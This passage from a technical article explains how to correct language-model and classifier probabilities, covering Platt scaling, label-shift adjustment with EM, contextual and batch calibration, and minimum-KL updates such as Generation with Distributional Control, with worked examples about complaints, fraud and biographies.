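AUC is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that did not happen. Platt scaling cannot improve AUC because it keeps the cases in the same order.

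About 83% of the test events did not happen, so always forecasting 17% would have given a Brier score of about 0.141. Claude's original forecasts scored worse than that, and all the corrected forecasts scored better. Platt scaling, which has two parameters, achieved about four-fifths of the calibrator's improvement. Learning from human forecasts lowered the score by only 0.003, and results varied by 0.001 to 0.002 between training runs. The human crowd scored 0.061, though part of its lead probably came from later information, since the Polymarket prices ran until the market closed.

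The calibrator had a larger advantage on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market that was not in its training data. With forecasts from Qwen3-32B, Platt scaling raised the ECE from 0.097 to 0.148 and isotonic regression raised it to 0.141, while the calibrator lowered it to 0.059. Platt scaling and isotonic regression probably raised the error because events happened more often on Kalshi, so a fixed correction fitted to lower forecasts lowered them too far. But the comparison may overstate the calibrator's advantage, because Dai and colleagues used the flawed version of Platt scaling that takes the probability instead of its log-odds.

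Poor human forecasts can undo the benefit. When Dai and colleagues replaced half of the forecasts in the training data with random numbers, the Brier score with Claude rose from 0.126 to 0.144, close to the score without any correction.

### Splitting the data and counting labels

A correction nearly always looks better on the cases used to fit it than on new ones. The user therefore needs separate sets of labelled cases for fitting and testing, plus a third set if choosing between several corrections. If labelled cases are scarce, the user can divide them into five parts, fit on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. The user can then fit the final correction on all the cases.

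Related cases, such as one customer's claims, should stay on the same side of a split, because the test will probably be too optimistic if they appear in both sets. For a correction meant for future cases, it is better to split by date, as Dai and colleagues did, and to test on events that happened after the language model's training data ended. The probabilities for all the cases should come from the model version, prompt and settings planned for deployment.

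No fixed number of labels is enough for every task. Suppose a calibrated model gives every answer a confidence of 90%. With 100 labelled answers, chance alone could lead temperature scaling to change that to anything from about 82% to 95%. With 1,000, the range narrows to about 88–92%. So 100 labels will help a model that is off by 30 points, but could easily make one that is off by three points worse. This may be why 32 labels helped Llama on AG News but hurt Qwen on SST-2.

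The precision of a fitted bias term depends mostly on the number of cases in the rarer class. With 12 frauds among 200 claims, the 95% margin of error for $b$ is at least ±0.58, so the corrected odds could be wrong by a factor of 1.8. With 100 frauds, the factor is about 1.2. At a fraud rate of 1%, finding 100 frauds takes about 10,000 randomly chosen claims.

Isotonic regression needs many more labels than Platt scaling because it estimates each step separately. Around 400 cases per step would keep the margin of error within five percentage points. Vector scaling has more parameters than the simpler affine map, and Estienne and colleagues found that it benefited from regularisation, especially with small datasets. A sensible approach is to start with Platt scaling, or one scale and a bias per class, and switch to a more flexible method only if it lowers the log loss on held-out cases. An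 overall correction can still leave errors within narrow groups, and correcting those requires labels from those groups.

An insurer can save work by oversampling suspicious claims for labelling, but frauds will then be more common in the sample than in practice, and the fitted bias will reflect the sample's fraud rate. Correcting the bias requires the true fraud rate but no further labels.

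## Correcting probabilities when only the base rate is known

A change in the base rate makes accurate probabilities wrong, but the new rate alone can be enough to correct them. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, describe a bank whose model sorts incoming messages. One message in ten is a complaint until a service outage raises the share to four in ten. Even if the model's probabilities were accurate before the outage, those for complaints are now too low because they are still based on the 10% rate.

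### Replacing the old rate with the new one

Let $\pi$ be the old share of complaints and $q$ the new one. Before the outage, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a message $x$ is a complaint ($C$) and not something else ($\bar C$):

$$\frac{p(C \mid x)}{p(\bar C \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{p(x \mid C)}{p(x \mid \bar C)}$$

After the outage, $q$ replaces $\pi$. Label shift is a change in how common the classes are while the inputs within each class stay the same, so under label shift the last fraction doesn't change. Dividing the new equation by the old one removes that fraction:

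$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{q/(1-q)}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

The prior odds of a complaint rise from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of 6. A message that the model scores at 60% has odds of 1.5:1, and multiplying by 6 gives 9:1, or 90%. A message scored at 10%, the old base rate, rises to 40%, the new base rate, because its text was no evidence either way.

With several classes, the user multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1:

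$$p'(k \mid x) = \frac{p(k \mid x)\, q_k/\pi_k}{\sum_j p(j \mid x)\, q_j/\pi_j}$$

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) motivates this formula with medical studies that recruit equal numbers of patients and healthy people. A model trained on such a study's data has a built-in base rate of 50%, like the fraud model whose training claims were half fraudulent.

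As Saerens and colleagues point out, the formula requires that the researchers chose cases only by their class. An insurer meets this condition if it labels every known fraud and a random selection of honest claims. If it picks claims that look suspicious, the honest claims in its sample will look worse than honest claims in general, and the formula no longer applies. (If it picks them purely by the model's score, the share of frauds at each score stays the same, and a correction fitted to those scores needs no adjustment.)

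### The starting rate of a prompted model

The formula needs the old rate $\pi$, which is easy to find for a classifier trained on labelled cases. A language model prompted to classify messages has no such rate, but it still favours some answers, and several methods estimate that tendency without labels.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced the bias of OpenAI's GPT-3 towards certain answers to three causes: it favoured answers that were frequent among the prompt's examples, answers near the prompt's end, and words that are common in ordinary text. When a prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On an encyclopedia classification task with equally common classes, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

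Their remedy, contextual calibration, replaces the input with a content-free string such as "N/A". With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. The method divides each class's probability by the probability that class received for "N/A", so that "N/A" itself gets 50%. A review scored at 80% positive would fall to about 71%. Accuracy rose by up to 30 percentage points across their tasks. Zhao and colleagues note that, despite the method's name, their goal differs from matching confidence to accuracy.

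An empty input can introduce a bias of its own. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan et al., 2023) gives the example of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. When both are replaced with "N/A", the two texts match, and the model tends to predict that one follows from the other. Random words caused similar problems. Batch calibration therefore averages the model's predictions over a batch of real inputs and, in effect, divides each class's probability by its average for that class.

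Both methods assume that all classes are equally common, which can make good probabilities much worse. Suppose 1% of insurance claims are fraudulent and a model's fraud probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Its average prediction is 1%, so batch calibration multiplies the odds of fraud by 99. A claim correctly given a 9% probability of fraud moves to about 91%. This problem doesn't show up in tests on balanced datasets, and many standard datasets are balanced or nearly so.

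*Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (Estienne, 2023) takes the target shares $q$ as an explicit input from the user. It replaces $\pi$ with the model's implicit prior, which is its average prediction over unlabelled cases. Users who know nothing about the shares can set every $q_k$ to the same value. Contextual calibration is the special case with equal $q_k$ and empty inputs as the unlabelled cases.

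Estienne tested both versions on GPT-2 XL, a small older model. Correction with as few as ten unlabelled cases reduced its errors on three of four tasks. On TREC, a set of questions whose six types range from 2% to 28% of the total, using the real shares worked better than assuming equal ones when there were enough cases to estimate them. On DBPedia, which has 14 classes of similar size, shares estimated from fewer than 80 labels made the results worse than no correction, so a rough base rate can be worse than a reasonable assumption.

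The correction also depends on where the unlabelled cases come from. If they come from the old population, the user can substitute their average prediction for the old rate, and the formula then adjusts the model's predictions to the new rate. If they come from the population whose rate the user knows, any gap between the average prediction and that rate is the model's bias, and applying the formula once usually doesn't close the gap.

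Suppose 30% of a bank's messages are complaints, but its model scores half of them at 90% and the other half at 30%, for an average of 60%. Using 60% as the old rate and 30% as the new one lowers the scores to 72% and 11%, which still average 41%. The user can instead fit a constant $b_k$ for each class, added to the log probabilities, so that the average corrected probability equals the known share:

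$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(k \mid x_i)\, e^{b_k}}{\sum_j p(j \mid x_i)\, e^{b_j}} = q_k$$

In the example, this gives 55% and 5%, which average 30%. Estienne shows that fitting the same constants by log loss on labelled cases leads to the same equation, with the observed class shares as $q_k$. The individual labels drop out and only their totals matter, so for this correction a reliable base rate is as good as a label for every case. What it cannot do is fit a scale, so it leaves general overconfidence in place. (Satisfying several known rates at once, such as one for each region, takes a more general update.)

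| Method | Source of the starting shares | Target shares |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Prediction for an empty input | Equal |
| Batch calibration | Average prediction over a batch | Equal |
| Estienne's method, no rates known | Average prediction over unlabelled cases | Equal |
| Estienne's method, rates known | The same | Supplied by the user |
| EM with the implicit prior | Average prediction over old cases | Estimated from new cases |

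### Estimating an unknown new rate

Sometimes the user knows that the rate has changed but not what it is now. The average of the model's probabilities over the new cases is a poor estimate, because those probabilities still start from the old rate. Saerens and colleagues solve this with expectation–maximisation (EM), a general method that alternates between estimating hidden values, here the classes, and estimating the quantities that depend on them:

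1. Take the old shares as the first estimate of the new ones.
2. Correct the probabilities of every new case with the formula for several classes, using the current estimate as $q$.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. This average is the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the word "refund" appears in 90% of complaints and 10% of other messages, and the model uses nothing else. At the old complaint rate of 10%, it correctly gives a message with the word a 50% probability of being a complaint and a message without it 1.2%. After the outage, 42% of messages contain the word, so the model's probabilities average 22%. Using 22% as the new rate raises the two probabilities to 71% and 3%, and their average to 32%. The next estimates are 37%, 39% and 40%. The procedure stops at 40% because the corrected probabilities, 86% and 7%, average 40% again.

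The same quantities provide a test of whether the rate has changed at all. For each new case, the denominator of the correction formula says how much more likely that input is under the new shares than under the old ones. Twice the sum of the logarithms,

$$2\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sum_k p(k \mid x_i)\,\frac{q_k}{\pi_k}$$

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution if nothing has changed, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are classes. If 42 of the first 100 messages after the outage contain "refund", the sum comes to about 31. With two classes, anything above 6.6 is significant at the 1% level, so the bank could detect the change from those 100 messages.

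Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes, then applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with other proportions. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average, and when it was 90%, EM estimated 85.6%. Both estimates lean towards the 50% training share, a sign that the network's probabilities were imperfect. At a true share of 10%, the correction still raised the percentage of correct labels from 90.1% to 93.6%, and knowing the true share would have raised it to 94.0%. The test for a change in proportions was significant in all ten runs at every changed share and in none of the ten runs without a change.

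An older method estimates the new base rate from the model's error rates. If a model flags 90% of complaints and 10% of other messages, and it now flags 42% of all messages, the new rate $r$ satisfies $0.9r + 0.1(1-r) = 0.42$, which gives 40%. Measuring the error rates requires labelled cases from the old population, but the new messages need only the model's labels, so the method also works with closed models that return no probabilities. In the experiment by Saerens and colleagues, it was less accurate than EM, with estimates of 18.1% and 80.9% for true shares of 10% and 90%.

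Later comparisons also favour EM, provided that the user first corrects the probabilities with labelled cases from the old population. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) reports that this combination did better than retraining the classifier with reweighted examples. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) explains that temperature scaling isn't enough for the first step because it leaves bias between classes, which EM can treat as a change in their shares. The paper's version of temperature scaling adds a constant for each class.

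*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a method intended to reduce this dependence on calibration. The method counts the top labels of the cases with the most confident predictions, then works through the rest in order of confidence and updates the estimated shares after each one. It was consistently more accurate than EM on two sets of images. I expect it to work poorly for rare classes because it counts only each case's top label. A good fraud model may give few claims a fraud probability above 50%, and the count would then miss most of the frauds.

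### A test on typed decision models

Iqbal and colleagues tested these corrections in October 2026 on typed decision models, which return a probability for each user-supplied option rather than text. They mainly tested Jev, a hosted model released the month before, which its vendor describes as calibrated. They compared it with two open typed models and DeBERTa-v3-large, an older language model they fine-tuned on each task.

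The five datasets contained requests to digital assistants (CLINC150 and HWU64), financial news (FPB), hateful and offensive posts (HateXplain) and questions sorted by type (TREC-6). To simulate a shift, Iqbal and colleagues drew new class shares at random and resampled the labelled test cases to match them. This changed only the shares, so the label-shift assumption held by construction.

They specified 35 statistical tests in advance. Twenty compared the open typed models with their underlying general models, and fifteen concerned shifts. After an adjustment for the number of tests, four of the shift tests were significant. Two showed that Jev's performance worsened more than DeBERTa's under the shifts on financial news, where Jev's ECE rose by 1.7 percentage points more. That result depended heavily on the 50 shifts they had drawn. Over 2,000 shifts, the average difference was only 0.4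 points.

The other two significant results came from EM with Jev's implicit prior, which lowered Jev's ECE by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 points on hateful posts. Jev's answers vary between identical requests, and this variation alone moved the ECE on hateful posts by up to 1.1 points. But the improvement on hateful posts was between 1.8 and 2.5 points in every set of shifts tested, so it is probably real.

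The table gives Jev's average ECE over a separate set of 200 shifts. "New shares known" applies the formula once with the true new shares, as a user who knows the base rate would. "Labels, then EM" first fits a temperature and class constants to labelled cases from before the shift.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | EM, implicit prior | EM, true old shares | New shares known | Labels, then EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
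| CLINC150 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| HWU64 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.051 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| FPB | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.172 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| HateXplain | 0.271 | 0.254 | 0.352 | 0.183 | 0.071 |
| TREC-6 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.037 |

Knowing the new shares helped much more than estimating them, but labels helped most wherever Jev was badly calibrated, because most of the error didn't come from the shift. Jev's ECE on hateful posts was already 0.279 on the original test set, and correcting for a new base rate can't fix probabilities that were wrong at the old one. The labelled sets had only 775 cases for financial news and 1,921 for hateful posts.

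The column for the true old shares shows that EM did much worse with the correct old rate than with Jev's own biased average. This happens because EM treats any difference between the average prediction and the old rate as a change in the population. On hateful posts, the typed models' average predictions put 44–58% of cases in the hate speech class, but its true share was 30.9%. The same problem affects the bank's model, whose scores average 60% when 30% of messages are complaints. If EM starts from the true 30%, its estimates climb to 60%, 78% and 89%, and eventually to 100%, although the population hasn't changed. If it starts from the implicit prior of 60%, that matches the average prediction, so EM leaves the probabilities and their bias unchanged.

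Contextual calibration did badly in the same study. For Tev1-4B, one of the open typed models, it raised the ECE on financial news from 0.090 to 0.245 and also made the labels less accurate. On hateful posts and financial news, it made the labels less accurate for every model that hadn't learned from the task's own data. Its effect on the other three datasets was mostly small and sometimes slightly helpful. I would not use it to obtain probabilities without testing it on labelled cases, and anyone who has labelled cases can fit a better correction.

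### When the correction fails

Label shift is most plausible when the class produces the evidence, as a disease produces symptoms. Flores and colleagues contrast this with cases in which the features influence the outcome. Suppose 10% of young drivers and 5% of other drivers make an insurance claim each year. If the share of young drivers rises from 20% to 60%, the overall claim rate rises from 6% to 8%, but each driver's risk stays the same. The label-shift formula would wrongly raise a young driver's probability from 10% to 13%.

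Even when the class produces the evidence, the inputs within the class can change along with its rate. Complaints after an outage are mostly about the outage and may look different from earlier complaints about fees. A model could score them too low or too high, and the ratio of base rates would not show which. For this reason, Iqbal and colleagues call their simulated shifts an optimistic case. The most direct check is to compare the corrected probabilities with outcomes in a small labelled sample of new messages. If they match, the assumption is probably good enough.

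Correcting for a new base rate can enlarge errors in the original probabilities. Suppose that before the outage, the bank's model gave a group of messages a 10% probability of being complaints, but only 3% were, an error of seven percentage points. After the outage, the corrected probability for such messages is 40%, but only about 16% are complaints, an error of 24 points.

EM's estimate of the new shares is less sensitive to miscalibration than the individual probabilities are. In a simulation with 150 classes, Iqbal and colleagues measured the estimate's total variation distance from the true shares. The distance was 0.069 with calibrated probabilities, compared with 0.355 for the old shares. Making the probabilities strongly underconfident raised it only to 0.093, and adding a random bias to each class raised it to 0.077. The class bias barely changed the model's ECE, which went from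 0.010 to 0.012, so a low ECE for the top answer doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are suitable for EM.

The correction multiplies each probability, so a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the base rates. This is a problem with Jev, whose interface rounds probabilities to two decimals. Jev gave the right answer a probability of zero on 0.4% to 7% of the test cases, depending on the dataset. Suppose a rare type of message goes from 0.1% to 10% of all messages. If a message had a 0.4% probability of being that type, the correction should raise it to 31%, but it stays at zero if the interface has already rounded the 0.4% down.

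Replacing zeros with a small number makes the correction possible, but in that example a floor of 0.1% would give a corrected probability of 10% and a floor of 0.4% would give 31%.

The right answer can also get zero probability because it isn't among the options. CLINC150 has 150 classes, so Iqbal and colleagues offered the models only the group of 18 or 19 that contained the right one. In practice, another program would have to choose the group. When they used a simple classifier for this, it chose the wrong group in 6.2% of cases. In those cases, the typed models and the general models they were built on still gave their top answer an average probability of 70–83%, and no base rate could have corrected them. Adding a "none of these" option would at least let the models assign some probability to the right answer being absent.

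### Thresholds and drifting rates

Suppose the bank's program handles a message automatically when the model is at least 90% confident in its label, and sends the rest to an employee. After the outage, this threshold is too lax for the label "not a complaint" and too strict for "complaint". A message scored at a 10% probability of being a complaint just qualifies for automatic handling as "not a complaint", but at the new rate 40% of such messages are complaints. A message scored at 60% goes to an employee, although "complaint" is now the right label for 90% of such messages.

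Applying the threshold to the corrected probabilities solves both problems. The bank can get the same decisions by keeping the original scores and moving the thresholds instead. It would then accept "complaint" at scores of 60% or higher and "not a complaint" only at scores below about 1.8%.

A single shift in base rates can raise the error rate much more than the average result suggests. Iqbal and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted 80% of cases before the shift, then measured the error rate among accepted cases afterwards. On financial news, Jev's error rate averaged 20.5% without a shift and 20.9% over 200 shifts. Some shifts moved cases towards classes on which the model was weak, while others did the opposite. The worst shifts raised Jev's error rate by 12 percentage points on financial news and 22 on hateful posts. One shift on financial news raised the error rate of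 Qwen3.5-4B, a general open model, by 35 points. A bank experiences one shift at a time, so the worst cases are more relevant to it than the average.

If the new rate is uncertain, the user can work out which scores the uncertainty affects. Suppose the share of complaints after the outage is between 20% and 40%. A 90% probability of a complaint then corresponds to a score of 80% if the share is 20%, and 60% if it is 40%. As with a single threshold, the model's scores mainly need to be accurate within that range, so the bank could spend its labelling budget on messages that score there, along with those near the corresponding limits for "not a complaint".

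A base rate that keeps changing must be re-estimated at regular intervals. Zhou and colleagues' running version of batch calibration gives every batch equal weight, so the hundredth batch moves the average by only 1% of the difference between that batch and the previous average. The estimate is stable, but too slow to follow a sudden change such as an outage. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) presents a version of EM that processes each prediction as it arrives and combines the new evidence with a prior distribution over the class shares.

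A simpler option is to run EM on a window of recent cases. A longer window gives a more precise estimate of the base rate but responds more slowly when the rate changes. Even if the bank could identify every complaint with certainty, 100 messages would measure a rate of 40% only to within about ten percentage points. Within that margin, the corrected probability for a message scored at 60% could be anywhere from 85% to 93%. With 1,000 messages, the margin on the rate shrinks to three points, but the estimate takes ten times as long to catch up when the outage ends.

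## Updating a whole distribution to satisfy constraints

Correcting a classifier for a new base rate changes a few class probabilities for each case. A model that writes biographies spreads its probability over a huge number of texts, and a rule that half of its biographies must be about women doesn't determine which texts should become more likely. For example, a model that wrote only two biographies, one of a woman and one of a man, could satisfy the rule, but it would be useless.

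Among the distributions that satisfy the constraints, the minimum-KL update selects the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

### The form of the closest distribution

Let $a(y)$ be the original model's probability for the text $y$, $f(y)$ a feature of the text and $c$ its required average. The problem is to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, a) = \sum_y p(y) \ln\frac{p(y)}{a(y)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y p(y) f(y) = c, \quad \sum_y p(y) = 1$$

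The standard method attaches a multiplier to each condition, $\lambda$ to the average and $\mu$ to the total, and sets the derivative for each $p(y)$ to zero:

$$\ln\frac{p(y)}{a(y)} + 1 - \lambda f(y) - \mu = 0$$

Solving for $p(y)$ gives

$$p(y) = \frac{a(y)\, e^{\lambda f(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y a(y)\, e^{\lambda f(y)}$$

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. It multiplies each text's probability by a factor that depends only on the text's feature value, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1 again. With several features, the exponent becomes $\lambda_1 f_1(y) + \lambda_2 f_2(y) + \cdots$, with one $\lambda$ for each constraint.

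Suppose a model writes about women in 7.4% of its biographies and the target is 50%. With $f(y) = 1$ for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, tilting multiplies the odds that a biography is about a woman by $e^\lambda$. The odds must rise from 0.074/0.926 to 1, so $e^\lambda = 0.926/0.074 \approx 12.5$ and $\lambda \approx 2.53$. After rescaling, every biography of a woman is 6.8 times as likely as before and every other biography is 0.54 times as likely. The relative probabilities within each group don't change, so the distribution of style and content within each group stays the same. If the feature were the subject's year of birth, each later year would multiply the weight by a constant factor.

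The solution also obeys a Pythagorean identity. For any other distribution $r$ that satisfies the constraints,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, a) = \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, a)$$

The divergence of any acceptable distribution $r$ from the original model is the minimum possible divergence plus the divergence of $r$ from the closest solution, $p$. For the biographies, the minimum is 0.65. Suppose a tenth of the original model's women are scientists, and $r$ meets the 50% target but makes half of the women scientists. The second term is then 0.26, and the total is 0.90 when rounded only after adding. Because the second term is zero only when $r$ equals $p$, the closest solution is unique.

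A solution exists only if some distribution over the texts the model can write has the required average. If that average is the highest or lowest possible, the exponent becomes infinite. For instance, requiring 100% of biographies to be about women means cutting the weight of every other biography to zero.

### Conditioning, Jeffrey's rule and maximum entropy

Three older rules are special cases of choosing the distribution closest to the original that satisfies the constraints. One is ordinary conditioning, which drops the texts that fail a condition and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) note in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that this gives the closest distribution when every output must satisfy the condition.

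Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, covers evidence that changes the probabilities of several exclusive categories without making any of them certain. If category $k$ had probability $\pi_k$ and should now have $q_k$, every text in it gets

$$p(y) = a(y)\,\frac{q_k}{\pi_k}$$

The biography example is Jeffrey's rule with two categories. The same ratio, $q_k/\pi_k$, corrects a classifier under label shift.

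Maximum entropy is the case where the starting distribution is uniform, since the distribution closest to uniform is the most evenly spread. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed it in 1957 for choosing probabilities from a few known averages. If someone knows only that a die's rolls average 4.5 instead of a fair die's 3.5, maximum entropy gives faces one to six probabilities of 5, 8, 11, 17, 24 and 35%, each about 1.45 times the one before.

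### Several known shares at once

A polling firm may know the shares of its population by age and by region, but not for each combination of the two. Adjusting simulated respondents to match the age shares usually changes the regional shares, and correcting those changes the age shares again. Iterative proportional fitting rescales the age-by-region table to match one set of shares, then the other, and repeats until both match. Pollsters call it "raking" when they use it on real respondents. Each rescaling is an application of Jeffrey's rule, and the procedure converges to the table closest to the original in KL divergence, provided that some table with the same zeros has the required shares.

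The same procedure can finish a correction that the base-rate formula leaves incomplete. In the bank example, the model's scores averaged 60% when only 30% of messages were complaints. The corrected table must have complaints at 30% of all messages and keep the two groups that the model scored differently at half each. Each round rescales the complaint and non-complaint columns to 30% and 70%, then rescales the two groups back to half each.

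| Round | Score of the first half | Score of the second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 72% | 11% | 41% |
| 2 | 61% | 7% | 34% |
| 3 | 57% | 6% | 31% |
| Limit | 54.6% | 5.4% | 30% |

Round 1 applies the usual base-rate formula. The rounds converge to the result the bank would get by fitting a constant for each class, so fitting constants is also a minimum-KL update. Throughout, the odds of a complaint in the first group stay 21 times those in the second, which preserves the model's evidence about which messages look like complaints.

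Constraints can also arrive one at a time. A new update can start from the distribution already updated to satisfy the old constraints and give the same result as starting from the original model, but it has to impose the old constraints again along with the new one. Otherwise it would disturb them, as each half-step in the table does.

### Arguments for the rule

One argument derives the rule from ordinary conditioning. If we draw biographies from the original model in batches of 1,000 and keep only the batches in which exactly half are about women, a biography picked at random from a kept batch has exactly the minimum-KL distribution, though such batches would be extremely rare. When the constraint is on the average of a quantity, the match becomes exact only in the limit of large batches. This result is called the Gibbs conditioning principle. In *Bayesian revision of a prior given prior-data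 conflict*, Bickel (2015) uses it to argue that someone who must replace a prior should take the closest acceptable one, because the revision then counts as Bayesian conditioning on learning which priors are acceptable. Bickel concedes that arguments from general classes of loss functions do not single out this rule.

Economists have tried to derive a similar rule from axioms. Zhao's *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* considers people who learn that one event is at least as likely as another. The axioms require, among other things, that people keep their beliefs if these already agree with the news, that the order of two unrelated pieces of news does not matter, and that people move no more probability than necessary. Suppose someone who thinks a die is fair learns that a one is at least as likely as a three, four or five combined. Zhao's rule raises the probability of a one to 1/3, lowers the probabilities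 of three, four and five to 1/9 each, and leaves two and six at 1/6 each.

These axioms lead to KL minimisation, but Zhao's figures come from minimising the divergence with the original distribution as the first argument. The update described here puts the new distribution first, which gives a one 31.7% and raises two and six to 18.3% each, although the news wasn't about them. Both orders give Jeffrey's rule when the constraints are the shares of exclusive categories. They give different results for comparisons like this one, for averages of quantities and for several overlapping sets of shares, so Zhao's axioms support the update only in the simplest case.

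The practical reason to keep a model close to its original distribution is that a model trained only towards a goal degenerates. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, trained GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, to satisfy 17 requirements on individual texts, such as containing a certain word or sounding very positive. Training on the reward alone produced strings like "high quality performance high quality performance product". A version with a KL penalty did better, but for the very positive texts it wrote the same sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 samples. Training towards the minimum-KL distribution gave the most varied output overall, though slightly fewer of its texts met the requirements than with the KL penalty.

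None of this shows that the constraints include everything that matters, which is where most objections to the rule begin.

### Generation with Distributional Control

Khalifa and colleagues' method, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), handles requirements that every text must meet and requirements on averages across texts in the same way. It first finds the target distribution, then trains a model to sample from it as a separate step.

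Finding the target means estimating the exponents. The method draws texts $y_1, \dots, y_N$ from the original model, gives each a weight $w_j = e^{\lambda f(y_j)}$ and computes the weighted average

$$\hat c(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, f(y_j)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

This is a form of importance sampling. An optimiser then adjusts $\lambda$ until the estimate is close to the target, without generating any new text. For a single yes-or-no feature, the answer is the ratio of odds, which is 12.5 in the biography example. The estimate's accuracy depends on how many examples of the rarer kind the sample contains. With 1,000 biographies, 74 of them about women, sampling error alone could leave the true share between about 44% and 56%.

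The result is a formula that scores any finished text, but a language model has to write one token at a time. GDC therefore trains a copy of the model to imitate the target:

1. Draw a text $y$ from a proposal model $q$, which at first is the original model.
2. Compute the text's weight, $a(y)\,e^{\lambda f(y)}/q(y)$.
3. Adjust the copy to make the text more likely, in proportion to that weight.
4. Whenever the copy is closer to the target than the proposal is, make it the new proposal.

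In the first rounds, a woman's biography therefore counts 12.5 times as much as a man's. Replacing the proposal matters for rare features because the original model would seldom produce a useful example. The whole procedure requires exact text probabilities and access to the network's weights, so it can't be used with closed models.

In 2020, Khalifa and colleagues tested GDC on a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies. The model was small even by the standards of that time.

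| Run | Requirement | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| 2 | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| 2 | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| 2 | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| 2 | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| 3 | Women / sports | 50% / 100% | 7.4% / 17.5% | 31.9% / 92.9% |
| 4 | Women / art | 50% / 100% | 7.4% / 11.4% | 36.6% / 88.6% |
| 5 | Women / business | 50% / 100% | 7.4% / 10.1% | 37.7% / 82.4% |
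| 6 | Women / science | 50% / 100% | 7.4% / 1.2% | 28.8% / 74.7% |

The paper's text and table differ slightly (the text gives 35.6% women for run 1, for example), so about 36% is a fair summary. At 36.7%, training had multiplied the odds of a woman by 7.3 instead of 12.5. The model missed its targets by the most when it had to write far more of something rare, such as science, and came close when it had to write less of something.

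### Why the trained model falls short

Some of the error may come from the exponents. Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting them once the squared distance from the targets fell below 0.01, which for a single constraint allows an error of up to ten percentage points. A run meant to reach 50% could therefore have been training toward as little as 40%.

The larger difficulty is turning weights on whole texts into probabilities for single tokens. After a partial text $s$, the exact solution gives the next token $w$ the probability

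$$p(w \mid s) = a(w \mid s)\,\frac{V(sw)}{V(s)}$$

where $V(s)$ is the average of $e^{\lambda f(y)}$ over all the ways in which the original model might finish $s$. Suppose the model opens 1% of its biographies with "Maria" and 3% with "James", and that 99% of the Marias and 1% of the Jameses turn out to be women. The exact solution raises "Maria" to 6.7% and lowers "James" to 1.8%. A trained network has to learn such averages from samples.

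Some features are hard to teach a model by fine-tuning it on examples that have them. Khalifa and colleagues drew a million GPT-2 texts, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing" and fine-tuned the model on most of them. When the model best predicted held-out examples, only 56% of the texts it generated contained the word. Further training raised the share, but only by overfitting.

Kim and colleagues prove that an efficient token-by-token model cannot match some target distributions exactly if P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. For example, a model might write a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, with the constraint that the solution be correct. To match the target, a new model would have to write only solvable puzzles, so it would need to determine whether a puzzle is solvable before writing any of the solution. If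 the conjecture holds, no efficient model can do this in general.

That is a worst case, though, and a subject's gender usually shows within a few words. Incomplete training is a more likely explanation for most of the shortfall in the biographies.

Blocking forbidden tokens during generation does not give the exact solution either. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows that blocking is the minimum-KL update for each token taken separately. Over a whole text, the result can be quite different from the minimum-KL update. Suppose a model begins half its texts with A and half with B, and that 10% of the A texts and 90% of the B texts would end up valid. Conditioning on validity reduces A's share to 10%, but blocking that only takes effect after the first token leaves it at 50%. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language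 Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) therefore defines the goal as sampling complete strings that satisfy the constraint while preserving their relative probabilities.

### Closing the gap by rejection

A trained model that is roughly right can serve as a source of drafts. Quasi-rejection sampling, which Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, draws a text from the trained model $q$ and keeps it with probability

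$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{a(y)\,e^{\lambda f(y)}}{\beta\, q(y)}\right)$$

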